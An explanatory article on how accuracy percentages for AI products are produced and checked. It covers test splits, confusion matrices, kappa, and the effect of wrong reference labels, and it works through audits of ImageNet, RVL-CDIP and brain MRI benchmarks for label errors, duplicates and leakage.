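# How accuracy figures for AI products are measured, and how to check one

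## What an accuracy percentage is and how it is produced

The accuracy of an AI product is the share of test cases on which its output matches the answer the testers treat as correct. A spam filter that puts 970 of 1,000 test emails in the right folder has an accuracy of 97%. Sellers and researchers often sum up a product with this number. Doctors use the same arithmetic to judge blood tests and scans. Several of the quantities have two names because the vocabulary comes from both medicine and computer science.

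Calculating an accuracy percentage takes a single division. Before that, people choose the test cases, decide the right answer to each one, and decide which cases the developers may see. Checking a figure means reviewing those choices.

### From a pile of cases to a percentage

Suppose a company has a tool that detects essays written by AI. Before it gathers any essays to test the tool, it has to decide what it wants to measure. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union advise testers to settle the purpose of the test first, and then to write a precise definition of the ability being tested, including what it leaves out. The company's definition of "AI-written" would need to specify, for example, whether it includes an essay that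 a student drafted and a chatbot polished.

Suppose the company then collects 5,000 essays, half written by AI and half by people. Each essay is a case, one item for which the tool gives one output. For other products, a case might be an X-ray, a sound recording or a question. Each case needs a reference label, the answer that counts as correct, which many people call the ground truth. Here the label is either "AI" or "human". The company can be sure of the label if it had a chatbot write the essay. For an essay from a student's folder, it relies on somebody's word that a person wrote it, so the label may be wrong. The tool scores a point whenever its output matches the label, even if the label is wrong.

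Next the company locks away 1,000 of the essays, 500 of each kind, and builds the tool with the other 4,000. A model adapts to the cases it learns from, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, explain, so its score on those cases is a poor guide to new ones. They describe a three-way split:

- Training data serve to fit the model's parameters, the internal numbers that learning adjusts.
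- Validation data serve for making choices, such as which of two designs to keep or when to stop training.
- Test data serve only to measure the product once the developers have frozen it.

The company might train on 3,200 essays, choose between versions on 800, and test on the last 1,000. The first two groups are development data because they helped shape the product. The last 1,000 essays are the held-out test set, which is a valid test only if there is no leakage. Leakage is any route by which information about the test cases reaches development.

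The EU's AI Act also distinguishes these three kinds of data. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and tune its non-learnable parameters. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

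The word "validation" is ambiguous. To a doctor, a validation study compares a new test with the best available standard, which is roughly what an engineer would call testing. Baygin and colleagues would keep the word "test" for data that played no part in development, and they count the cases used to decide when to stop training as development data, whatever their label. So a "validation accuracy" of 97% may come from a held-out test set or from the 800 essays the company used to choose between versions.

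A single random split, with 80% of the cases for development and 20% for the test, is simple and common, but the result depends partly on which essays happen to land in the test. The experiments in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) use 5-fold cross-validation instead. With 5,000 essays, that would mean dividing them into five parts of 1,000, training on four parts, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set once. The final figure then draws on all 5,000 essays. But it comes from five separately trained models, so it describes the company's way of building a detector rather than the specific detector it ships.

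Products built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also complicate the split. Most datasets for evaluating modern AI models contain only a test set, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, because these models gain their abilities by training on a different task, typically predicting the next word of a text. A company could make an essay detector by writing instructions for a general-purpose chatbot, without training a model itself. It would still need development data, because if it tries ten wordings of the instructions on a few hundred essays and keeps the best, those essays have helped to shape the product.

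The testers then run the finished tool on the 1,000 essays in the held-out set. They need a protocol, a fixed procedure that specifies which items to use, how to present them to the model and how to score its outputs. For example, it specifies whether the tool gets the whole essay or only the opening page, and whether it gets more than one try. The number of tries matters because many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input.

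The last steps are to compare each output with the correct answer and divide the number of matches by the total number of outputs. When there are only two possible labels, an output either matches or it doesn't, but other tasks need a rule for what counts as a match. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a researcher who has a model do 1,000 multiplications of three-digit numbers and defines accuracy as the share of answers that match the correct product. Under this rule, an answer that is off by one is as wrong as an answer that is off by a hundred thousand. To capture the difference, the researcher can also report the average size of the error, which is a separate measure.

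### The two-by-two table

Suppose the tool misses 15 of the 500 AI-written essays and wrongly flags 15 of the 500 human-written ones. The full result fits in a small table called a confusion matrix.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags the essay** | 485 true positives | 15 false positives | 500 |
| **Tool does not flag it** | 15 false negatives | 485 true negatives | 500 |
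| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means that the thing sought, in this case AI authorship, is present. It doesn't imply approval. A false positive is a case that the tool flagged but should not have, and a false negative is one that it should have flagged but missed. Some tables have the truth in the rows and the tool's output in the columns, so it helps to read the headings before the numbers.

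Google's machine-learning course defines accuracy as true positives plus true negatives, divided by all cases. Here that is (485 + 485) / 1,000, or 97%. Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives the same. Other measures separate the two, and each uses only one row or column of the table.

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it does not flag. *Diagnostic tests 1* (Altman and Bland, 1994) gives the standard definitions of both. Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall". Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. For the essay tool, all three measures equal 485 / 500, or 97%, but only because the invented example has as many positive cases as negative ones and the same number of errors in each group.

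They differ in a less tidy example. In *How to read a paper*, a guide for doctors, Greenhalgh (1997) imagines ten men on trial for murder, three of them guilty. The jury convicts two of the murderers and four innocent men, and acquits the third murderer.

| Measure | Calculation | Essay tool | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct outputs / all cases | 970 / 1,000 = 97% | 5 / 10 = 50% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | true positives / all truly positive cases | 485 / 500 = 97% | 2 / 3 = 67% |
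| Specificity | true negatives / all truly negative cases | 485 / 500 = 97% | 3 / 7 = 43% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | true positives / all flagged cases | 485 / 500 = 97% | 2 / 6 = 33% |

Sensitivity and precision have different denominators. Sensitivity is the share of guilty people whom the jury convicted, while precision is the share of convicted people who are guilty. Altman and Bland point out that a doctor in a clinic has only the test result to go on, and so wants to know what share of patients with an abnormal result really are abnormal. A teacher with a flagged essay is in the same position, so sensitivity is no direct help and the teacher needs the precision.

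Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive. It is 50% in the essay test and 30% in the courtroom. Prevalence sets how much each kind of case counts towards accuracy:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

For the jury, that gives 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.2 + 0.3, or 50%, as before. Precision also depends on prevalence, most visibly when the thing sought is rare.

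Every number in the table also depends on a setting called the threshold. Many detectors produce a score rather than a yes or a no, and the product flags a case when its score passes the threshold. If the essay tool scores each essay from 0 to 100 and the company raises the threshold from 50 to 70, the tool flags fewer essays of both kinds. It might now miss 28 AI-written essays and wrongly flag only 2 human ones. That would still make 970 correct outputs and an accuracy of 97%, but sensitivity would fall to 94.4% and specificity would rise to 99.6%. According to Google's course, raising the threshold tends to produce fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it tends to do the reverse. Choosing the threshold is part of development, so Baygin and colleagues assign that choice to the validation data, not the test set.

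### A model, a product and a product in use

Readers of a percentage also need to know whether it describes the model or the product. The model is the trained program, which the essay company might have bought from someone else. The product is that program plus the instructions, the threshold, any filters and the screen that the teacher sees. Testers can measure either one, and they can measure the product before or after customers start using it.

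Accuracy figures for models mostly come from public benchmarks. A benchmark is a published set of cases with reference labels and a scoring rule, so that different teams can compare results. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes the classic recipe as splitting the data into training and test sets, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. The resulting score describes performance on particular items. A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly has scored 86% on those 500 questions. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that hardly anyone cares about those 500 questions themselves. People quote the score because they expect it to hold beyond the test.

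The scope of an accuracy figure depends on how accuracy is defined. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). The two need different calculations, above all for the uncertainty around the figure. Neither measures performance on a different kind of task. In its AITE programme, NIST tests models on sealed data that their developers cannot see, but its *FAQs* still caution against expecting similar results on new data and new tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes automated benchmarks as common and useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but unable to meet every purpose.

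The 97% for the essay tool comes from a different kind of test, one the maker ran on its own product. Such a test can fit the product far better than any benchmark, because the maker can collect the kind of essays its customers will submit and run the complete tool at the threshold it will ship with. But the maker also controls every step, from defining "AI-written" to calculating the percentage, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that private companies often evaluate models on nonpublic data without disclosing how they designed the evaluation.

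*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), another NIST publication, observes that tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of what real users do. It calls for repeated measurement after release as well. Accuracy is hard to measure at that stage because cases in real use arrive without reference labels. The tool flags an essay, the teacher talks to the student, and quite possibly nobody ever establishes who wrote it. To get an accuracy figure for the tool in a school, someone would have to sample the essays that went through it, including unflagged ones, and find out who wrote each one. The result would apply only to that school and that version of the tool.

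A buyer who reads "97% accurate" on the company's website first has to find out which of these the company measured. The buyer also needs to know who decided which essays were AI-written, and how they knew. Had the developers already seen the test essays, or very similar ones? Which mistakes counted as errors, and at what threshold? What share of the essays came from an AI, how hard were they to tell from the human ones, and what sorts of people wrote the human ones? How many essays were tested? A score of 97% could mean 97 correct out of 100 or 9,700 out of 10,000, and chance could have moved the result from 100 essays much further.

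## Who supplies the right answers

A product that scores 97% was right about that often if the reference labels are sound. If some of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy may be higher or lower, and a reader can't tell which from the percentage alone. So anyone checking a figure should find out early where the labels came from.

### Sources of reference labels

The most trustworthy label is a fact established later, independently of anyone's reading of the test case. A biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, and a repayment record can settle whether a borrower defaulted. Such facts are slow and often expensive to obtain, and exist for only some cases. Doctors rarely take biopsies from patients who look healthy, so a test set of biopsied patients leaves out most of the people the product will be used on. Biopsies can also be wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*,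 a guide to bias in medical imaging studies, notes that sampling error can produce false negatives in the reference test.

Developers often use an expert's reading of the same image that the product sees as the right answer. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them the labels came from a human reading of the same image, and only eight used an independent reference. The review also reports that in human cadaver jaws, where microscopic examination of the tissue gave the true answer, a single digital X-ray had a sensitivity of 27%, against 89% for a three-dimensional CT scan. A study in dogs put the sensitivity of plain X-rays at 77%, so it is uncertain how much disease they miss. If the cadaver result holds, an AI that agreed with the X-ray readers on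 every tooth would score 100% while missing nearly three quarters of the disease.

A panel of experts who label each case separately and then settle their differences will make fewer mistakes than one expert, at several times the cost, but they can still all miss what an image doesn't show. Who sits on the panel also matters. In a study that compared veterinary radiologists with commercial AI software, the researchers treated the majority opinion as the correct answer and counted the AI's reading as one of the votes. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on that study, objects that this is circular because the AI's vote helped determine whether its own answer was correct.

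When only one person labels the data, nobody catches the mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), one volunteer judged whether photographs were labelled correctly, and some of the photographs had known answers. On those, the volunteer was right 86% of the time, missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels and never rejected a correct one. The volunteer marked 28% of all items as unclear, an option that a developer in a hurry might not allow.

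Crowd workers, whom developers hire online and pay by the task, make large test sets affordable, but their error rates can be high even on simple questions. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses crowd labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday categories such as cat and truck. One worker's label per image was wrong 17.2% of the time, and a label that combined several workers' answers was wrong 9.0% of the time. Combining answers removes random slips but not the mistakes that workers share. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, give an example from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers use to compare image-recognition models. A picture labelled as a Saharan horned viper was actually of a sidewinder, an American snake that looks nearly identical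 to a non-expert. A majority vote among crowd workers would probably have given the wrong answer. The team identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Some companies count an answer as correct unless a customer complains, as in one claim of 97% accuracy for a gunshot detector. This method costs nothing, but it counts every error that customers don't notice or report as a correct answer. A product that is wrong 90 times in 1,000 scores 97% if its customers report only 30 of those errors.

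Existing records, such as diagnoses in hospital files, are cheap and plentiful, but people made them for other purposes, and a product that learns from them can learn their faults. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, warns that a model may appear accurate because it reproduces historical bias. If doctors have long overlooked a disease in one group of patients, a model that also overlooks it will match the records.

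Software tests can supply labels automatically, since a program that passes its tests counts as correct. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier study in which AI reviewers had rejected many correct programs. The verification code for one of the benchmarks defined its checks but never ran them. Under the original scoring, Farrag's six AI reviewers rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct when they also had to explain and fix any fault. That rate fell to 5.9% after Farrag excluded doubtful programs and settled disputed labels. Even the first round of checking had let through 79 programs with real defects, so some of the reviewers' supposed mistakes were correct rejections.

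Finally, a developer can have another AI model write the labels. Guo asked two leading models to judge whether images had the wrong label. On ImageNet photographs that other classifiers had failed, the models were correct 86% of the time when they jointly judged a label wrong, and they caught 68% of the wrong labels. They did much worse on ImageNet-A, a different set of difficult photographs, where they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the human volunteer found. Volkov and colleagues add that when a model labels the test on which it is later evaluated, the score may measure its consistency with its own labels rather than its ability.

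### Definitions, blinding and adjudication

Labellers need a written definition of each category, and writing one is harder than it seems. Volkov and colleagues expected that earlier research on ImageNet's faults would let them fix the rules before relabelling it. But their seven annotators kept finding cases that the rules didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror as a face. The team first asked for every visible object, then found that the result depended on how hard each annotator looked, and switched to objects that a person notices at first viewing. They had to revise definitions partway through and recheck images they had already labelled.

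Blinding means that the labellers don't know what the product answered. Without it, a labeller who is unsure may accept the product's answer, which raises the score. But under complete blinding, people forget categories and overlook objects. In an earlier relabelling of part of ImageNet, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators saw a model's 20 likeliest answers beside each image to help them remember the options. Volkov and colleagues also showed model suggestions, without naming the model, and acknowledge that these may have nudged the annotators. In defence of the practice, they cite a test on difficult images where the AI model GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, who accepted its answer about half the time on a second look. Suggestions probably improve labels overall, but they shouldn't come from the product being tested.

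Adjudication settles disagreements, usually by having a senior person review the case. The choice of cases to review can affect the score. Suppose the company with the essay detector scores 970 out of 1,000 and then rechecks only the 30 essays on which the tool and the label differ. It finds that ten of the labels were wrong, corrects them and reports 98%. Each correction is justified, but nobody has looked for wrong labels among the 970 matches, where corrections would lower the score. A fair recheck also includes a random sample of the matches.

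### Measuring agreement between labellers

When no later fact can settle the right answers, the usual evidence of label quality is how often independent labellers agree. The percentage of agreement can mislead when the thing sought is rare. If two teachers read the same 1,000 essays and each flags 30 as AI-written, they agree on 94% of the essays even if they flag none of the same ones.

| | Teacher B flags | Teacher B does not flag | Total |
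|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher A flags** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Teacher A does not flag** | 15 | 955 | 970 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

They agree on 15 + 955 = 970 essays, or 97%. But two people who each flagged 3% of the essays at random would also agree on most of them, because both would leave nearly everything unflagged. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

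kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two teachers flagged essays at random at these rates, both would flag an essay with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and neither would flag it with probability 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.9418. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.6 indicate high agreement and values below 0.4 indicate low agreement. If each teacher had flagged half the essays and they had still agreed on 97%, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.94.

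Some statisticians regard the low value as a defect of kappa. For *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether researchers assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. Agreement was 84%, yet kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend an alternative, AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and came out at 0.88. For the two teachers, AC1 would be about 0.97.

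That recommendation is questionable for checking labels. At least one teacher flagged 45 of the essays, which are the ones that matter for a detector, and the teachers agreed on only 15 of them. In the data from Zec and colleagues, one evaluator put no trials in the community group, while the other two put four and six there. The evaluators agreed mostly on the common kind of trial, so a kappa near zero is a good reason to doubt their labels for the rare kind. Readers can calculate either measure if the developer publishes the whole table.

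A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right. If a tooth is diseased but the X-ray doesn't show it, two dentists who read the X-ray can agree that the tooth is healthy and both be wrong.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose the essay detector is truly right on 97% of essays, and the company tests it on 10,000 essays, 5% of which are mislabelled. Assume the detector's errors are unrelated to the label errors. There are only two possible answers, so when the detector is wrong about a mislabelled essay, its output matches the label.

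- Of the 9,500 correctly labelled essays, the tool gets 97% right, which gives 9,215 matches.
- Of the 500 wrongly labelled essays, the tool gets 3% wrong, which gives 15 matches.

The total is 9,230 matches, so the measured accuracy is 92.3%. In general, with true accuracy *a* and a share *e* of wrong labels:

measured accuracy = *a* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e*

A flawless tool would score 95% on this test.

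Now suppose the company trained the tool on labels from the same source, and the tool learned to make the same mistakes. It matches 9,700 of the labels, a score of 97%. If it repeated all 500 wrong labels, 500 of those matches are errors, so the tool was right on only 9,200 essays and its true accuracy is 92%.

The tool may have repeated only some of the wrong labels. If *e* is the share of labels that are wrong and *r* is the share of those that the tool repeats, the true accuracy is the measured accuracy plus *e* × (1 − 2*r*). When 5% of the labels are wrong, matching every correct label gives a score of only 95%, so a tool that scores 97% must have repeated at least 40% of the wrong ones. Its true accuracy on this test is therefore between 92% and 98%. A score above the share of correct labels is a sign that the product has learned labelling mistakes.

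According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, sensitivity and specificity can also come out too high or too low, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to err on the same patients. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that sensitivity and specificity come out too low when they depend on unreliable expert readings, and that a correction using kappa can raise them to their proper level.

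Other corrections use the known error rates of the reference. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives formulas for calculating the true numbers from a flawed reference. Suppose specialists label 64 of 1,000 scans as diseased, and earlier checks have shown that they catch 90% of diseased scans and wrongly flag 2% of healthy ones. The number of truly diseased scans is then (64 − 0.02 × 1,000) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 50. Nineteen of the 64 scans labeled diseased are healthy, and the specialists missed five diseased ones. This method requires that somebody has already measured the specialists against a better reference.

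### Wrong labels in well-known image tests

Some labels in published test sets are wrong, although researchers long treated them all as correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first systematic audit of labels across many test sets, covering ten widely used sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged labels that a trained model's predictions contradicted, and five crowd workers looked at each flagged case, or at a sample where there were too many. They confirmed about half of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, which researchers commonly use as a test set, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or about 6%. These figures are minimums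 because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

The audit also gave evidence that models repeat wrong labels. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels in ImageNet as it stands did not change the ranking of models. But Northcutt and colleagues calculated that a modest rise in the share of mislabelled images would put the smaller ResNet-18 ahead of the larger ResNet-50.

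Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 photographs and found about twice as many errors. By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show objects from several categories, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. These numbers depend on who does the relabelling. Guo compared the Volkov group's labels with those from an earlier effort, ReaL. The share of original labels judged wrong was 11.1% in one set and 15.7% in the other, and for 86% of images the two sets agreed on whether the original label was right.

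The accuracy of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6% when measured against the new labels, while EVA-02, a model trained with ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. This roughly matches the arithmetic, since wrong labels lower the score of a model that makes unrelated errors but have little effect on the score of one that has learned to repeat them. Part of the gain comes from more generous scoring, however, because any of an image's valid labels now counts as correct.

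Wrong labels are a particular problem in tests meant to be hard. Developers often build these tests by keeping the cases that current models get wrong, which selects mislabelled cases as well as difficult ones, because a model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled case is marked wrong. In November 2026 Guo measured how often this happens, using ImageNet and its two sets of corrected labels. All 66 classifiers in one group missed the same 1,892 images. Of the images in this set for which the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were what the builder of a hard test would want, a correctly labelled picture of a single object in which no model named anything present. The stricter the filter, the larger the share of wrong labels among the remaining images.

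This affects some published tests more than others. ImageNet-Hard keeps images that one model failed under 324 different crops. Guo found that 32% of the photographs it took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the filtering, and the error rate was 10% based on the volunteer's blind labels, no worse than in ImageNet. This human review is one likely reason for the lower rate, but the ImageNet-A filter also limited the model to 200 categories, which weakens the effect.

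Even after the labels are corrected, a model's score depends on which labels and images count. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo accepted both the old and new labels. It rose from 64.3% to 65.3% when Guo accepted only the new labels and dropped images with no valid category. In that second case, the model gained credit for answers that matched corrected labels but lost credit for answers that matched wrong ones.

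### The audit of RVL-CDIP

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) audits far more than labels. RVL-CDIP is the standard test for programs that sort scanned pages by type, such as letter, invoice or résumé. It has 400,000 pages in 16 categories: 320,000 for training, 40,000 for validation and 40,000 for testing. The pages come from tobacco company files made public through litigation in the United States. The labels come from existing records, probably made by staff at the library that hosted the files. The best published accuracy is 98.8%, for a model called LayoutLLM.

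Nobody had published definitions of the 16 categories, so Larson and Leach wrote them. When the same kind of page appeared in two categories, they often assigned it to the one where it was more common. Bank cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages they sampled and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they assigned cheques to "budget". Seven student volunteers read all 400,000 pages over about two years and recorded whether each one fitted its category. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" answer but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so the audit is more likely to have missed errors than to have marked correct labels as wrong. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the readers' agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two raters.

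About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all pages, 5.2% fitted none of the categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted two or more. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters, and most of the relabeled letters were memos. Larson and Leach acknowledge that a different team might draw the line between letters and memos elsewhere, and this would change their total.

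These errors make the score of 98.8% suspicious. The review found a faulty label on 4,317 of the 40,000 test pages. A model that scores 98.8% differs from the labels on only 480 pages, so it must have reproduced at least 3,837 of the faulty labels, or 89%. One small group of pages shows how this happens. Some pages in the collection carry only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of those are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including the 11 pages that had other labels.

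A model can also match the assigned labels by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task. During the litigation, the parties stamped identification codes on the pages, and about 92% of pages carry one. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type. A classifier given only information about the codes, such as their position and digits, was 69% accurate, compared with about 6% for random guessing. When the researchers erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy of Donut, a published model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. For the models they trained themselves, most of the loss came from pages with a disputed label or no valid one. On those pages, the codes had helped the models guess a label that the content didn't support.

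The researchers also searched the training set for duplicates of the test pages, counting both second scans of the same page and copies of the same form with different entries. They found at least one duplicate for 35.2% of the test pages. The search missed about one matching pair in six, so the true share is probably higher. Models trained on the original data were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on test pages without a duplicate. Image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP did about as well on those pages as on the full set, so the pages weren't harder in themselves.

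To test the models on other documents, the researchers collected 1,002 pages from a public document repository and the web. Most of these pages were recent and had never existed on paper. Models that use only the page image scored 16 to 28 points lower on them, while three models that rely on the text scored only 2 to 6 points lower.

RVL-CDIP contains only images, so each research team working with models that read text has to convert the images to text with recognition software of its own choice. Larson and Leach trained identical models on the output of two programs, Amazon's Textract and the free Tesseract. Accuracy was 4.1 to 8.3 points higher with Textract. Successive generations of LayoutLM, a leading family of models, differ by less than one point. A published gain of half a point may therefore reflect better text recognition rather than a better model.

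The researchers then repaired the defects, first one at a time and then together, while keeping the recognition software the same. These are the results for LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the models they trained:

| Condition | Test pages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels and pages | 40,000 | 94.8% |
| Corrected test labels, same model | 36,446 | 94.6% |
| Corrected labels in training and test | 36,446 | 97.5% |
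| Original labels, test pages without a duplicate | 25,923 | 93.0% |
| Original labels, codes erased from the test pages | 40,000 | 92.7% |
| All repairs together, model retrained | 23,132 | 96.5% |

Correcting only the test labels barely changed the score. On the pages with a new label, the model still gave the old, wrong answer 76% of the time and the corrected one 16%. It improved only after the researchers retrained it on corrected labels.

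After all the repairs, the 13 retrained models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before. Better labels raised their scores more than removing duplicates and codes lowered them. Some of that gain comes from dropping pages that no model could have classified correctly, and the new scores are for retrained versions of the models, not the versions originally tested. The published version of Donut, which the researchers did not retrain, fell from 95.2% to 86.0%.

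## Keeping the test cases out of development

A program could store the company's 4,000 development essays with their labels and look up every essay it receives. It would score 100% on those essays but have no basis for labeling any others. Trained models rarely store cases so literally, but flexible ones can come close. A model's score on cases used to develop it therefore reflects both what it learned about the task and what it memorized about those cases, and only new cases can separate the two.

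Leakage breaks this separation, often unnoticed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed reviews that had looked for leakage in published research and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts don't measure how common leakage is, and they grow as researchers review more fields. Among reviews that state how many papers they examined, the share affected varies widely. One review of legal prediction found leakage in 156 of 171 papers, while one of brain imaging found it in 18 of 122.

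Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed four studies that predict civil wars, in which complex models had outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in any of the four. They add that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. A percentage on a website gives a buyer even less information than a paper does.

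### Splitting by patient, author or site

A random split works if the cases are independent of each other, but often they aren't. Suppose 250 students wrote the company's 2,500 human essays, ten each, and the company puts a random 20% in the test set. Each test essay will almost certainly have another essay by the same student in development, since the chance that the student's other nine essays all land in the test set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Even with two essays per student, 80% of the test essays would share an author with an essay in development. The tool could then learn to recognize particular students, which wouldn't help at another school.

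The remedy is to draw students at random instead of essays, and to put everything a student wrote on the same side. The AI-written half needs the same treatment, because ten essays that a chatbot wrote from one prompt are also near-copies. Other products need other units:

| Keep together | Near-copies that a random split separates | Who or what is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Neighbouring slices of one scan, repeat visits | Patients, but not hospitals |
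| Author | Drafts and essays by one student | Authors, but perhaps not assignments |
| Site | Images from one scanner or laboratory | Hospitals, schools or factories |
| Date | Records from the same weeks | Cases from after development ended |

Whether the test set should contain new people depends on how people will use the product. A voice assistant that adapts to its owner can fairly be tested on later recordings of the same people, but a rescue drone has to work with strangers, so it should be tested on people who aren't in its training data. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a system that recognizes ten rescue gestures in drone video, with a reported accuracy above 99%. Its developers had filmed only six people and put a random 10% of the samples in the test set, so the people in the test set were also in the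 training data. Varga relies on the split and the published charts rather than a new test, so it's still unknown how far the score would fall with strangers. The developers could find out by training on five people, testing on the sixth, and repeating this until they have tested on each person once.

### Two audits of medical images

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) audits the three public collections of brain MRI scans that researchers use most to train and test tumour classifiers. Published accuracies on these collections routinely exceed 98%.

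Perceptual hashing, a common way to find near-copies, reduces each image to a short code and compares the codes. It wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in a collection of chest X-rays, because chest X-rays all look much alike. The team instead shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and measured how closely each pair correlated, counting a correlation of 0.98 or more as the same scan. This method found no duplicates in the chest collection. In the most widely used collection of brain scans, it found that 460 of the 1,600 official test images, or 28.8%, had a near-copy in the training set.

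Shared patients are harder to detect, because two slices through the same tumour are different images. The brain collection has no patient numbers, but some of its images come from an older release that does. That release contains 3,064 slices from 233 patients. The team traced 201 test images to it, and for 192 of them (95.5%), the training set contained another slice from the same patient. It is unknown how many of the other 1,399 test images share a patient with the training set.

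The collection also offers a shortcut, because its images without tumours come from a different source than most of its images with tumours. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model on file properties alone, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 0.5. The best of their image networks reached 0.989, and a popular one, ResNet-50, reached 0.967. The networks had no access to the file properties, so this doesn't prove that they relied on the source. But pictures carry traces of where they came from, and a model could score high on this test by learning those traces and little about tumours.

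Despite so much leakage, removing the 460 near-twins did not lower the average score on the full task, which also requires identifying the type of tumour. Average balanced accuracy across nine networks rose by 0.009, and the best network scored 0.950 both before and after. Vangala and colleagues suggest that the duplicated images may be harder than the rest, that the training may have been too short and too varied for the networks to memorize single scans, or that the shortcuts make memorizing unnecessary. To test the first explanation, they tried two general-purpose models that had never trained on these collections. One did better on the duplicated images and the other did worse.

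The team's patient figures suggest another explanation. Removing near-duplicates still leaves other slices in the test set from patients whose images the networks had trained on. If most of the remaining images were like this, the team was comparing two test sets made up mostly of leaked images.

Testing on a second collection would normally settle such doubts, but 82.9% of its images are also in the first. After the team removed the overlap, 559 images remained, and the networks' average score on them was 0.030 lower.

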